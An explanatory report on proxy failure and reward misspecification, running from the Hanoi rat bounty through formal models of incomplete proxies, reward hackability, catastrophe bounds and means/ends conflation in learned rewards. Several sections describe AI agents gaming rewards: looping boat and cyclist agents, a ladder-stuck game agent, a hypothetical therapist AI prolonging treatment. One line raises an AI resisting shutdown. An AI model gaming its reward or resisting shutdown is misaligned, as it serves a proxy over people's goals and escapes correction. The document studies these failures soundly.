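# Can simple optimisers serve distant goals through immediate reward signals?

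## Goals, rewards and proxies

A reward signal is immediate feedback that strengthens or selects behaviour, such as a burst of dopamine in an animal's brain, a cash payment, a test score, a click or a passed software test. Institutions and AI developers use such signals to steer behaviour towards distal goals, which are outcomes that arrive much later or that nobody can measure directly, like a good education or software that works. Evolution has produced a similar arrangement in animals. A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for a distal goal. The signal often acts on a simple optimiser, a process that raises one number by reinforcement, selection or search, with no independent understanding of what the number stands for. Researchers in economics, neuroscience, ecology and artificial intelligence have all asked when raising the number also serves the goal and when it does not.

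In Hanoi in 1902, the proxy that officials rewarded diverged from their goal. The French colonial government had built sewers under the European quarter, and brown rats had moved into them. Officials feared that plague would arrive by ship and rail from southern China, so the city began paying for dead rats. Michael Vann, the historian who found the records, told Franceschini in *The Great Hanoi Rat Hunt* that they were about a hundred identical forms covering April to July. Officials recorded a few hundred kills a day at first, then commonly 7,000 to 14,000, and on one day more than 20,000. To collect the bounty, a resident only had to bring a tail to the police station. After three months, the authorities discovered that people were farming rats, cutting off their tails and releasing them to breed, while smugglers brought in more from across the surrounding region of Tonkin.

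John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023) begin their general account of such failures with this episode in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*. They add that when the programme ended, people released the now worthless rats and the rat population surged. The surge is probably less secure than the rest of the story, because Vann's summary ends differently, with the authorities falling back on quarantine and on burning the belongings of the sick. The kill counts cannot settle whether the surge happened, because they show how many rats people claimed payment for rather than how many rats Hanoi had.

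### Regulator, goal, agent, proxy

John and colleagues describe every case of this kind with four roles. The regulator is the part of a system that pursues a goal by giving feedback, here the colonial government. The goal is the state the regulator seeks, here fewer rats. The agents are whatever the feedback acts on, here the residents who brought in tails. The proxy is the property of the agents, or of what they produce, that the regulator uses to approximate the goal. The government first used rat corpses as its proxy, then switched to tails after the heaps of corpses became a nuisance.

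None of the roles requires a mind. Peahens act as a regulator when they choose mates by plumage. The peacocks are the agents, the plumage is the proxy, and the quality of the offspring is the goal. John and colleagues treat addiction the same way, with dopamine signals as the brain's proxy for value. One entity can also be both an agent and a regulator, as a department is when it answers to general management and sets targets for its own staff.

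Economists know the pattern as Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who described it in 1975 while discussing monetary policy. The familiar wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from Strathern in 1997. John and colleagues prefer the term proxy failure, by analogy with "market failure". They use it for any divergence of the proxy from the goal, even if the proxy still has some value.

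A regulator can reward only what it can observe and attribute, which John and colleagues call a limit of legibility. In Hanoi, rewarding the goal itself would have required a continuous census of rats in the sewers. Even with a census, the city could not have worked out what to pay each person, since a fall in the total benefits everyone, including those who did nothing. To design a proxy that matched the goal under all circumstances, a regulator would also have to anticipate every consequence of every action an agent might take. The Hanoi officials who set a bounty on rat tails did not anticipate that people would farm rats.

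The remaining reason is that a regulator has to rank its options to choose between them consistently, so that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. Such a ranking amounts to placing the options on a single scale, however many measurements go into it. John and colleagues concede that some goals, especially social ones, do not fit on one scale. A regulator that chooses consistently will use one anyway, and whatever the scale leaves out will have no influence on the choice.

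### A pressure towards failure

An imperfect proxy can remain useful for a long time. John and colleagues argue that a pressure towards failure arises when two conditions hold together. First, a higher proxy score must have consequences for the agents, such as more money, more offspring or a stronger habit, and the pressure grows with the stakes. Second, the system must be complex enough to contain several causal routes to the proxy, some of which bypass the goal.

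Three kinds of action illustrate the second condition. Some serve the goal without affecting the proxy, such as blocking the pipes through which rats enter houses. Others serve both, such as killing a wild rat and handing in its tail. Others raise only the proxy, such as smuggling in a rat from the countryside. The regulator rewards the proxy to encourage actions that serve both. But agents look for the easiest way to raise it, and John and colleagues observe that actions which raise the proxy alone often seem to be easier. Agents therefore shift effort towards these actions, sometimes away from useful work that earned no reward. Hanoi was worse than the general case because breeding rats directly damaged the goal.

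This can happen without anyone cheating. If agents merely vary at random and the regulator keeps those with the highest scores, the process will eventually find whatever raises the proxy most efficiently. The search also changes the conditions that made the proxy a good one. Before the bounty, a severed tail was decent evidence of a dead rat because nobody had a reason to cut one off a live animal.

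John and colleagues argue that there is a pressure towards failure, but they say explicitly that failure is not guaranteed. Several things can hold it back. In some biological signals, the proxy has a direct causal link to the goal, and an animal cannot fake it. In others, the agents' tricks lead only to inflation, in which everyone's score rises, the regulator raises the bar, and the ranking stays informative. A regulator may also tolerate some noise. John and colleagues put most weight on pressure on the regulator itself. A company whose staff chase internal targets at the expense of profit will eventually go bankrupt, so its managers have reason to watch the targets. Where a regulator faces little such pressure, as in some public institutions, John and colleagues expect failure to last longer and spread further.

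The cases are numerous and come from fields whose researchers rarely read each other's work, which makes a common mechanism plausible. But the paper's main table was compiled from cases in which somebody had already alleged a failure, so it can't show how often proxies fail. The paper also acknowledges that nobody has rigorously tested its hypothesis that proxies diverge more from goals in more complex systems. Even a proxy that works is compatible with the theory, since one can always suppose that some constraint held the pressure back. The account is more useful for deciding what to look for in a particular case (the stakes, the ways to satisfy the proxy without serving the goal, the constraints) than for forecasting. Mathematical models can state the conditions more exactly, but only by simplifying the system.

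### Whose goal has failed?

The journal published the article with 20 commentaries and a reply. In one commentary, Pernu argued that if proxy failure occurs in neurons and peacocks as well as in governments, talk of goals and agents is misleading and the theory needs a more basic description. He proposed adaptive control, the branch of engineering concerned with controllers that adjust to uncertain or changing conditions. Organisms and evolutionary processes would then be described as hierarchies of control systems, and what counts as failure would depend on the level. An addict's life may be going badly, for example, while the dopamine system, taken by itself, succeeds.

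In their reply, John and colleagues welcome this as a research programme but doubt that it removes the problem, because a controller has a target state, which they consider a goal. This seems right as a point about vocabulary. They mostly agree with Pernu about levels, and hold that proxy failure exists only relative to a particular choice of regulator, goal and agent. They disagree with his suggestion that the encompassing system supplies the correct goal. A market encompasses its customers, but firms pursuing profit can sell those customers things that exploit their reward systems. In that case, they say, the goals of the individual people should arguably come first.

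The same issue arose with peahens. Nonacs argued that a peahen's real goal may be attractive sons, in which case she is after the beautiful tail itself and nothing has failed. The authors accept this as a valid reading but maintain that it is still worth asking whether the tail indicates anything else. So a claim that a proxy has failed is incomplete unless it specifies whose goal is at stake.

Examples from other commentators led the authors to distinguish open from closed proxy failure. In open proxy failure, the measure was poor from the start, for reasons unrelated to optimisation. A count of public appearances, for instance, may be a bad measure of what a university contributes to society. In closed proxy failure, the measure gets worse because agents optimise it. The two cases can call for opposite advice, because relying more on the proxy may still bring the goal nearer in an open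 failure but tends to make matters worse in a closed one. The original article concerned only closed failure, which is what "proxy failure" means from here on.

### Reward, value and delay

Hanoi paid promptly for each tail. Many rewards come well after the act that earned them, and a learner needs some way to connect the two. Reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies learning from reward, has exact terms for this. The reward is the number that an agent receives after a single step. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each situation. The return is the sum of the rewards from some step onwards, usually with discounting, which means that later rewards count for less. The designer picks a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and the return is

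r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and so on. The value of a state is the return that the agent can expect from that state onwards if it follows a given policy.

A rat is at a fork in a maze. If it turns left, it gets 1 pellet of food and the run ends. If it turns right, it passes through two empty chambers and gets 3 pellets on leaving the second. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, turning left has a return of 1 and turning right has a return of 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 3 = 2.43, so right is better. With γ = 0.5, the return for turning right falls to 0.25 × 3 = 0.75, so left is better. The two returns are equal when γ is about 0.58. The example also shows the difference between reward and value. Entering the first chamber brings no reward, but when γ is 0.9 the chamber has a value of 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 for a rat that will keep going.

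The rat can learn this without foreseeing the pellets. In temporal-difference learning, a standard method, the agent keeps an estimate of the value of each state. After every step, it moves the estimate for the state it has just left part of the way towards the sum of the reward it received and the discounted estimate for the next state. Suppose that it moves half the way and that all the estimates start at zero. The first run to the right changes only the estimate for the second chamber, which rises from 0 to 1.5. On the second run, the estimate for the first chamber rises by half of 0.9 × 1.5, or about 0.68, although that chamber contains no food. On the third run, the estimate for turning right at the fork rises to about 0.30, and with repetition it approaches 2.43.

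This is the best case for simple optimisers. Each correction uses only what is available within a single step, and together the corrections lead the rat to a reward three steps away. But the method needs some exploration. A rat that tried the left arm first would rate it at 0.5, and if it always chose the arm with the higher estimate, it would never try the right arm. The delayed reward must also appear in the signal eventually.

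A goal may be distant because it comes late or because the reward does not measure it. Learning of this kind helps only with the delay. Under the Hanoi rat bounty, a resident who planned years ahead and did not discount future payments would have built a larger rat farm, because nobody was paid for a fall in the number of rats.

Farming rats for their tails is an example of reward hacking, which is behaviour that scores well on the reward signal but serves the goal badly. Reward tampering, or wireheading, means raising the signal by interfering with the mechanism that produces it. Bribing the clerk who counted the tails would have been an example.

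### Three standards for success

Whether an immediate reward "serves" a distant goal depends on how strict a standard we apply. We distinguish three standards, using names coined for this report.

The strictest standard, *same optimum*, requires that whatever maximises the reward also maximises the goal. If the goal in the maze is the most food per run, the discounted return meets this standard at γ = 0.9 and fails it at γ = 0.5. The Hanoi bounty clearly fails it, because collecting the most tails requires having many rats.

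*Net improvement* requires only that optimising the reward leave the goal better served than before. A bounty could pass this test despite some rat farming, if people killed many more rats than they bred. Applying the test requires a measure of the goal that is independent of the proxy, and the evidence from Hanoi is thin. John and colleagues write that the underground rat population seemed unaffected even as the number of corpses soared.

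*Timely correction* allows the reward and the goal to diverge, as long as someone notices and changes the signal or the agent before the loss is large. Officials in Hanoi noticed after about three months. If residents then released the rats they had farmed, as John and colleagues report, cancelling the bounty caused further damage, and officials would have had to correct the problem before the farming began.

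## A worked model of maximising part of what matters

A proxy can diverge from its goal simply because it leaves something out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) studied this case with a mathematical model in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. They were writing about AI systems, but the model applies equally well to a school authority that rewards test scores. The model includes no cheating or uncertainty, so any harm comes from the omission.

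A state of the world is a list of numbers, s = (s₁, s₂, …). Each number is the amount of one feature that people care about, such as happiness or beauty. The true utility U(s) is a single number for how good the state is overall, and it rises with every feature. Resources are limited, which the model represents with a cost function C(s) that also rises with every feature. Only states with C(s) ≤ 0 are feasible. Each feature i has a minimum value bᵢ. The proxy is a function of some but not all of the features, and it rises with each one it includes. The optimiser can be any process that moves through feasible states until the proxy is as high as it can go.

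### Why omitted features fall to the floor

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimiser settles on a state, every feature that the proxy omits is at its lowest possible value there. Suppose instead that some omitted feature were above that value. Lowering it slightly would leave the proxy unchanged and free some resources, which could be used to increase a feature that the proxy includes. That would raise the proxy, so the optimiser could not have settled on that state.

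The argument depends on the shared budget. The optimiser lowers the omitted features only because they use resources that could raise the proxy. If maintaining a feature took no resources, lowering it would free none, and the proof would fail.

Leaving every omitted feature at its floor can be harmless. Neth gives an example in *Against Proxy Optimization*. Two features x and y share a budget of x + y ≤ 5, and true utility is x + 2y. A unit of y uses as much of the budget as a unit of x but adds twice as much utility, so the best plan is to spend the whole budget on y. Maximising a proxy that counts only y leads to the same plan.

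### One proxy, two starting points

Neth's main example has a different budget. True utility is x + y, where x might be happiness and y beauty. A state is feasible if 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20 and neither feature is negative. Each extra unit of a feature uses twice as much of the budget as the one before, so a mix of both gives more utility than either alone. The best state is about (3.32, 3.32), with a utility of 6.64.

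Beauty is hard to measure, so the proxy is x alone. Maximising it pushes y down to 0 and x up to about 4.25, for a utility of about 4.25. This can be a loss or a gain, depending on the starting point. Utility falls by about 1.75 from (3, 3), where it is 6, but rises by about 0.25 from (2, 2), where it is 4.

The route matters too. Suppose the optimiser uses up any spare resources before it starts cutting y. From (3, 3) it can raise x to 3.58 without touching y, which takes utility to 6.58. After that, it can raise x only by lowering y. At first a small increase in x lowers y by about one and a half times as much, and near the end by about nineteen times as much.

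| Start | Utility at the start | Highest utility on the way | Utility at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 6 | 6.58, at (3.58, 3) | 4.25 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 6, at (4, 2) | 4.25 |

The proxy fails the same-optimum standard from both starting points, because (4.25, 0) is not the best state. It passes the net-improvement standard from (2, 2) but not from (3, 3). Even the run from (2, 2) goes on too long, because after reaching (4, 2) it loses most of what it had gained.

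Neth defines a measure for each comparison. If s⁰ is the starting state and s* the state that maximises the proxy, then

ideal proxy loss = max U − U(s*)

actual proxy loss = U(s⁰) − U(s*)

Ideal proxy loss is about 2.40 here wherever the optimiser starts. It is also the most utility that anyone should give up to find and maximise the true utility instead of the proxy. Actual proxy loss is 1.75 when the optimiser starts at (3, 3) and −0.25, which is a gain, when it starts at (2, 2).

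### When is a loss certain?

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell looked for a condition under which any incomplete proxy must eventually do harm. Neth calls their condition Compactness:

For every number u, the set of states with C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u is closed and bounded.

The condition is roughly that, however low a standard of utility one sets, going far enough in any direction will either exhaust the resources or bring utility below the standard. The floors are not part of this condition. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that it is equivalent to a guarantee about every proxy that omits something. For any level of utility, however low, optimising the proxy will eventually bring utility down to that level or below it, provided the floor under an omitted feature is low enough.

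Neth's example satisfies Compactness, and lowering the minimum value of y illustrates the theorem. If the minimum were −10 instead of 0, the optimiser would reduce y to −10, but x would rise only from 4.25 to 4.32, so utility would end at −5.68. With a minimum of −100, utility would end near −96.

The pattern also holds with more than two features. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate it with a recommendation system that has four: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is their sum, and the budget limits the sum of their squares to 100, so the best state has 5 of each and a utility of 20. When they optimised a proxy made of revenue and engagement quality, utility rose at first, levelled off and then fell. It ended below its starting level whichever two features they put in the proxy.

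Neth has two objections to Compactness. It is too weak to explain actual losses, because the guarantee depends on how low the floors are. The run from (2, 2) satisfies Compactness and still ends in a gain, since y cannot go below zero. Compactness is also too strong, because it excludes any utility function with a lower limit. With such a limit, every feasible state meets the minimum, including states in which some feature is hugely negative, so the set in the definition is unbounded. Yet proxies can still fail. If 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)) replaces x + y, utility always lies between 0 and 1, so Compactness no longer holds. But the new function ranks all the states exactly as before, so maximising x leads to the same bad corner.

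He proposes two replacements. Let S be the set of states that are affordable and respect the floors.

*Minimal Balance*: if s maximises U over S, then sₖ > bₖ for at least one omitted feature k.

*Actual Balance* means that some omitted feature k is above its floor in s⁰, and that U(s⁰) > U(s) for every s in S with sₖ = bₖ.

Minimal Balance means that the best possible world contains some of a feature that the proxy omits. Since optimising the proxy removes all of that feature, the proxy must fail the same-optimum standard. Actual Balance means that the present world contains some of an omitted feature, and that losing all of it would leave things worse than they are now, whatever was gained in exchange. In that case, the proxy must eventually fail the net-improvement standard too. In the example, Minimal Balance always holds. Actual Balance holds at (3, 3), where utility is 6, because the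 best state without any y has a utility of 4.25. It does not hold at (2, 2).

These conditions also assume less about utility. Compactness requires a numerical scale, while Actual Balance requires only a ranking of states and Minimal Balance requires only a fact about the best states. This is an advantage for goals such as a good education, where a ranking is about the most anyone could defend.

Actual Balance comes close to assuming its conclusion. The first theorem already shows that the omitted features go to their floors, and the condition adds only that this would be worse than the status quo. It is still useful because it turns a vague worry into a question about a particular case, namely whether the proxy omits anything whose complete loss no gain in the measured features could make up for. Neth's example is a university department that maximises its number of publications. Many more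 papers may be worth a small drop in the significance of each, but no number of papers would make up for losing significance entirely.

All of these results concern the long-run outcome. They do not cover how fast the optimiser reaches it or how utility changes on the way. An optimiser that stops early or cannot move every feature may never reach that outcome.

### Hackable rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask whether an increase in the proxy could ever come with a decrease in the true reward, at any point and by any route. Write J₁(π) for the expected return of a policy π under one reward function and J₂(π) for its expected return under another. The pair of reward functions is hackable if there are two available policies, π and π′, such that

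J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

In other words, the two reward functions put some pair of policies in opposite orders.

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward is 1 for each clean room. If the proxy rewards only cleaning the attic, the pair of rewards is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the other two rooms but lower on the true reward. If the proxy gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom, the pair is unhackable, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward.

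That safety disappears once the robot can act at random. A robot that always cleans only the attic earns a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 1. One that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times out of ten earns a proxy reward of 0.9 but a true reward of 1.9, so the proxy ranks the two robots in the wrong order.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this is general. Among all stochastic policies (those that may choose actions at random), a pair of reward functions is unhackable exactly when both rank every policy identically or one gives every policy the same value. This is because a policy's expected return is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation, with later occasions discounted. If each policy is treated as a point whose coordinates are these frequencies, a reward function is like an evenly tilted surface over the points. The stochastic policies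 fill a solid region, so from a point inside it one can step in any direction. If two surfaces tilt in even slightly different directions, some step goes up one and down the other.

Looking only at policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy does not help, because those policies also fill a solid region. But if we consider only a finite list of policies, at least two of which behave differently, then for any true reward there is an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward.

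Almost every proxy is therefore hackable in this sense, but that is weak evidence that a given optimiser will do harm. The definition requires only that a reversal exist somewhere among the possible policies, however small it is and whether or not any learning process would find it. The definition is also symmetric, so it counts policies that do badly on the proxy but very well on the true reward. Skalse and colleagues remark that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way. If the cleaning robot learns to clean the attic and the bedroom and its habits in the kitchen stay the same, both rewards go up, although the pair is hackable. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking, and suggest that later work weight each reversal by its size or probability.

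### How bad can it get?

Because the scale is arbitrary, a loss of 1.75 could be minor or disastrous. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) try to establish when a misspecified reward leads to disaster. Their agent knows its environment and picks the policy that maximises a fixed proxy. Both the proxy and the true reward depend only on outcomes, not on how the agent brings them about.

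Performance in this model is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V, which lies between the performance levels of two ignorant agents. The first knows nothing about the world or about what people want. A humanoid robot with an untrained neural network, for example, will probably fall over and lie there, useless but harmless. The second is a supremely capable robot that maximises a random reward function. It is much more dangerous, since it may rearrange the world into something that no one wants.

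The main theorem sets a minimum on how much information a safe proxy must contain:

bits needed ≥ (1/p) × D(V, q)

Here q is roughly the true reward from maximising an unrelated objective (the average plus half a standard deviation). D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probabilities, here V and q. It grows as q approaches zero, which happens when good outcomes are rare. The other factor, p, is a capable agent's best chance of bringing about any particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. If p is small, the proxy has to identify many acceptable outcomes, because most of them will be unattainable. If the proxy contains less information than the bound requires, an agent that fully optimises it will on average do worse than the threshold.

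Whether the bound is prohibitive depends on the numbers put into it. With V = 0.5, q = 0.001 and p equal to one in a million, it comes to about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is tiny next to the data that AI developers use. Marklund and colleagues reach a prohibitive figure by using illustrative magnitudes that have not been measured. They suppose that a single outcome might take terabytes to specify and that the proxy might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

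The theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are statistically independent, so that learning how good one outcome is reveals nothing about any other. This is a strong assumption, since people judge new situations by their resemblance to old ones. A second theorem relaxes it by sorting outcomes into known groups that each share a single reward, but the groups must still be independent. Both theorems also assume that what people want is independent of which outcomes are attainable. The paper proves that catastrophe follows under these conditions, but how closely the real world resembles them is still open.

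A third theorem, called Goldilocks' Law, is more encouraging. It adds a penalty for departing from the starting policies, much as developers do when they keep a language model close to its original version. Unless the starting policies are all equally good, some proxy and some limited amount of optimisation will then raise utility above its starting level on average, however few bits the designer can convey. This matches the run from (3, 3), where utility rose before it fell. But the theorem gives no way to find the right amount of optimisation, and the gain may be very small.

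The same authors refine the notion of catastrophe in a further paper. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, compare an agent's performance V with two reference points. The baseline value B is what happens if nobody deploys the agent. The orthogonal value O is the value of a course of events that has nothing to do with human preferences, which they make precise as the simplest random process that is independent of those preferences. Performance is η-catastrophic, for η between 0 and 1, if

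V ≤ ηO + (1 − η)B.

An η of 1 means the agent has wiped out the baseline's whole advantage over a world indifferent to people. The authors chose that world as the reference point, rather than the worst possible outcome, because the usual worry is an agent with the wrong goal, not a malicious one.

They calculate both values for a 48-by-48 grid with one place to seek and one to avoid. Past human effort has brought the world close to the good place, and without the agent people would keep moving towards it. The baseline is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the favourable starting position and 3.7 from expected further progress. The orthogonal value is 0. An agent that merely froze the world would therefore score 4.1, making its performance about 0.47-catastrophic. Neth's actual proxy loss would be zero for this agent, because he compares the result with the starting state, not with what people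 would have achieved by themselves.

The paper offers a definition and does not prove that any agent will perform this badly. It acknowledges that nobody would call a walk across a grid a catastrophe, and gives a more intuitive example from the computer game Minecraft. Players may spend years building a city, but a process simple enough to describe in a dozen symbols of code will almost certainly not contain one. The paper presents this as an informal argument.

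### Changing the proxy, or stopping

Neth's example is small enough to try out remedies. At (4, 2) the optimiser has used the whole budget, and a little more spending on y would add four times as much utility as the same spending on x. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call this quantity, utility gained per unit of cost, the sensitivity of a feature:

(∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

If the supervisor switched the proxy from x to y at (4, 2), the optimiser would move back along the budget limit. At (3.32, 3.32) the two sensitivities are equal, so no further trade between x and y helps and the supervisor can stop.

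Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a version of this for any number of features. If the proxy always contains the features with the highest sensitivities, utility keeps improving until the leading sensitivities are equal. This requires an optimiser that wastes no resources and moves slowly enough for the supervisor to keep up. To guarantee the best possible state, the proxy must pair the most sensitive feature with the least sensitive one at every step while all the others stay constant. The proofs also assume compactness, smooth functions and non-increasing returns.

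Neth objects that this takes more measurement than the original problem allowed. The supervisor must be able to measure any feature that might enter the proxy, and must know how much each one contributes to true utility in the current state. Someone who knew all that would hardly need a proxy. Holding the omitted features constant would work in the example, where fixing y at 3 and maximising x leads to a utility of 6.58, but in practice it means protecting a long list of things that no one has written down. Neth still accepts that revising a proxy or using several at once can help, though neither will protect a feature that nobody can measure.

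Stopping when things get worse demands less of the supervisor, who needs to know only whether true utility is rising or falling, not by how much or why. Along the routes in the table, this rule would halt the optimiser at 6.58 from (3, 3) and at 6 from (2, 2). It would miss the best state both times but avoid most of the damage, so it would meet the standard of timely correction.

Even the direction of change can be hard to see. If nobody notices the decline in y in the run from (3, 3) until y has fallen to 1, x is by then 4.17 and utility is 5.17, already below its starting value. Other causes may also hide a policy's effect. If a natural disaster strikes while a good policy is in force, true utility falls even though the policy is helping, and a supervisor who stops the policy in response will have drawn the wrong conclusion.

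Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that whether periodic checks are enough depends on how fast the optimiser can do harm. If it can destroy any amount of an omitted feature for a tiny gain in the proxy, no interval between checks is short enough, and the only safe choice is to switch it off before it starts. A supervisor who notices the harm in time must also be able to stop it. Neth points out that laws or institutions may keep a failing policy going, and that an AI system might not let people switch it off.

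## An agent that stops at the means to its goal

In the models of the last section, proxies did harm by leaving something out. A proxy can also do harm by rewarding something that people want only because of what it leads to. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) imagine an AI assistant that watches Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. The assistant can't tell from this choice whether vegetables are an end for her or a means. She may like them, in which case the assistant should cook them more often, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health, in which case it should look for a healthier ice cream.

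In reinforcement learning, an end brings reward, while a means may have only value. A proxy conflates the two when it rewards an agent for being in a promising state as if the state were good in itself. This encourages the agent to go through the same stages as a person would, but Marklund and colleagues constructed a small example in which it leads to the worst possible result.

### Three states

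The agent in the example is in one of three states. The common state has a reward of 0, the means has a reward of −1, and the end has a large reward M. At every step the agent chooses to move or to stay. A move out of the common state succeeds only with a small probability ε and leads to the means. A move from the means always leads to the end. From the end, the agent always returns to the common state. The person wants the highest average reward per step over the long run.

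Let M be 100 and ε be 1%. An agent that always moves spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, then one step at the means and one at the end. The cycle takes 102 steps and earns 99, so the average is 99/102, or about 0.97 per step, the highest possible here. An agent that moves to the means and stays there gets −1 per step, the lowest possible.

Suppose the proxy is correct except at the means, where it gives a reward of 5. The full cycle now yields 105 in 102 steps, or about 1.03 per step, while staying at the means yields 5 per step. An agent that maximises the proxy will therefore go to the means and stay there.

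A smaller error would have had the same effect. With these numbers, staying at the means beats the cycle as soon as the proxy gives more than 0.99 there, which is less than a hundredth of what it gives at the end. The threshold is this low because the end is so hard to get back to. If an attempt to leave the common state succeeded half the time, a cycle would take only four steps on average, and staying would be better only if the proxy gave more than 33 at the means.

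A short-sighted agent would be safer. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying at the means forever returns 50 under the faulty proxy, while going on to the end returns at least 5 + 0.9 × 100 = 95. The agent prefers staying only when the discount factor is above about 0.96. Heavy discounting, which kept the rat from the larger reward in the maze, would here protect the agent from an error in the proxy.

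### A little conflation is enough

Marklund and colleagues define conflation exactly. Write r for the true reward, V for the value of each state under the best policy, and r̂ for the proxy. The proxy conflates reward and value if

c r̂ + k = (1 − β)r + βV

for some positive number c, some number k and some β above 0 and no greater than 1. The numbers c and k only rescale and shift the proxy, which doesn't affect how it ranks policies. β is the degree of conflation. At β = 1, the proxy simply pays out the value.

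The example never ends, so a plain sum of rewards would grow without limit. Value here therefore means the total reward expected from a state onwards, relative to the long-run average. Only differences in value matter, so the common state can be given a value of 0. The proofs in the extended version, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), contain formulas for the other two values.

| | Common state | Means | End |
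|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | −1 | 100 |
| Value | 0 | 97.06 | 99.03 |
| Proxy with β = 0.06 | 0 | 4.88 | 99.94 |

The means has almost as much value as the end because it is only one step away. The gap of 1.97 is the penalty of 1 at the means plus the average reward of 0.97 for the extra step. Mixing even a little value into the reward therefore greatly increases the proxy's reward at the means and barely changes it at the end. A β of 6% gives roughly the reward of 5 at the means used above. Staying at the means becomes the better choice at a β of about 2%.

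Marklund and colleagues prove that, however small the minimum degree of conflation in this example, every policy that maximises the proxy gets the worst possible average, −1, if the end is rewarding enough and hard enough to reach. The proof's thresholds are conservative. For a β of 6%, they require M to be above 2,500, although the agent already gets stuck when M is 100.

This goes further than the hackability result of Skalse and colleagues, because here a small error changes the policy that comes out on top.

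### Why choices reveal value

Designers sometimes deliberately reward an agent for the means to its goal. An agent rewarded only at the end of a long task may explore for a long time before it finds anything to learn from, and intermediate rewards speed up its learning. Marklund and colleagues recall a boat-racing game in which the agent got points for hitting targets along the course. It learned to drive in circles, hitting the same targets repeatedly, and never finished the lap. A simulated cyclist that Randløv and Alstrøm trained in 1998 got a reward for moving closer to its destination, and learned to ride around it indefinitely.

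Conflation can also happen by accident when a program learns the reward from people's choices. In the usual method, people pick the better of two short clips of behaviour, and the program looks for a reward function that tends to give the chosen clips the higher total reward. (Chat assistants, covered in a later section, also depend on rewards learned from human judgements.) The method assumes that people judge a clip by the rewards inside it. But people also care about what the situation at the end of a clip might lead to, just as someone choosing between two cars thinks about how each will age.

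Marklund and colleagues therefore suppose that a person scores a clip by its rewards plus the value of its final state. Take two clips that start at the means, one where the agent moves to the end and one where it stays. The reward at the start is the same in both, so it cancels, and the choice depends only on the difference in value between the two final states, which is 1.97. Under the standard formula for noisy choices, the person correctly prefers the move about 88% of the time. But the program doesn't account for value, so it treats the 1.97 as a difference in reward. Its estimate makes the end only slightly more rewarding than the means, when the true difference is 101.

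Marklund and colleagues prove that this happens in any environment of the kind they study, provided that the clips last a single step, both clips in a pair start from the same state, the comparisons link all the states together and the data are unlimited. The learned reward then equals the value function plus a constant, which is full conflation (β = 1). In the three-state example, the learned reward is about 97 higher per step at the means than in the common state. As long as M is above a low threshold (about 1.01 when ε is 1% and 2.33 when ε is 50%), the agent that maximises the learned reward gets −1 for every ε between 0 and 1, so this result no longer requires the end to be hard to reach.

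Longer clips contain more of the actual rewards, so the program learns some mixture of reward and value. Marklund and colleagues write that this also leads to severe misalignment, but their theorem covers only single steps.

An obvious remedy is to design the program to account for people looking ahead. Van Roy's lecture notes *Reward Learning* (2025) describe a method that he and Marklund proposed in 2024. It scores each clip by its rewards plus the value of its last state, and learns the reward and value functions from people's choices. The single-step clips above wouldn't be enough alone to separate the two functions, because the reward cancels out of every comparison. Marklund and colleagues also doubt that any method will separate them perfectly, which is a problem if 2% conflation is enough to make an agent stop at the means to its goal.

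### From the example to real tasks

Marklund and colleagues expect trouble in environments where some states offer a high reward but the agent can't visit them often, while others offer high value and are easy to visit often but have a reward well below average. They leave a general theorem for such environments to future work. They warn that their definition is probably too strict for real cases, since a learned reward is unlikely to be an exact weighted mixture of r and V. They expect only that people's anticipation of later rewards will strongly influence the learned reward.

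Their best evidence is from a video game, Montezuma's Revenge. To complete the level, the player has to climb a ladder and get a key, and after that there is nothing more to earn. In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues trained an agent on this game with a reward learned from people. The agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. A video of the run shows that the learned reward is high while the agent is climbing. That fits the theory, since the agent can stay on the ladder, which is only a means, indefinitely but can reach the goal only once. But this is a single observation that the authors interpreted afterwards, and it doesn't include a measurement of β.

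They also describe a hypothetical AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. In exposure therapy, a patient might first resist the urge to wash their hands for a minute, then for longer and longer periods. A reward learned from choices between transcripts of human therapists would probably credit the short periods as a sign of progress. A cured patient leaves and generates no more reward, so the therapist could earn the most by asking for one minute of restraint over and over. A company that noticed this would fix it, and an early enough fix would meet the standard of timely correction. Marklund and colleagues worry that the therapist would then be drawn to another means, which would need its own fix.

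### Paying for progress

The boat and the cyclist could collect their bonuses repeatedly because going back cost them nothing. Potential-based shaping removes this possibility. The designer gives every state a number Φ(s), its potential, which is a rough estimate of how promising the state is. When the agent goes from state s to state s′, it receives the true reward plus a bonus of

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

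where γ is the discount factor. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that this bonus never changes which policies are best.

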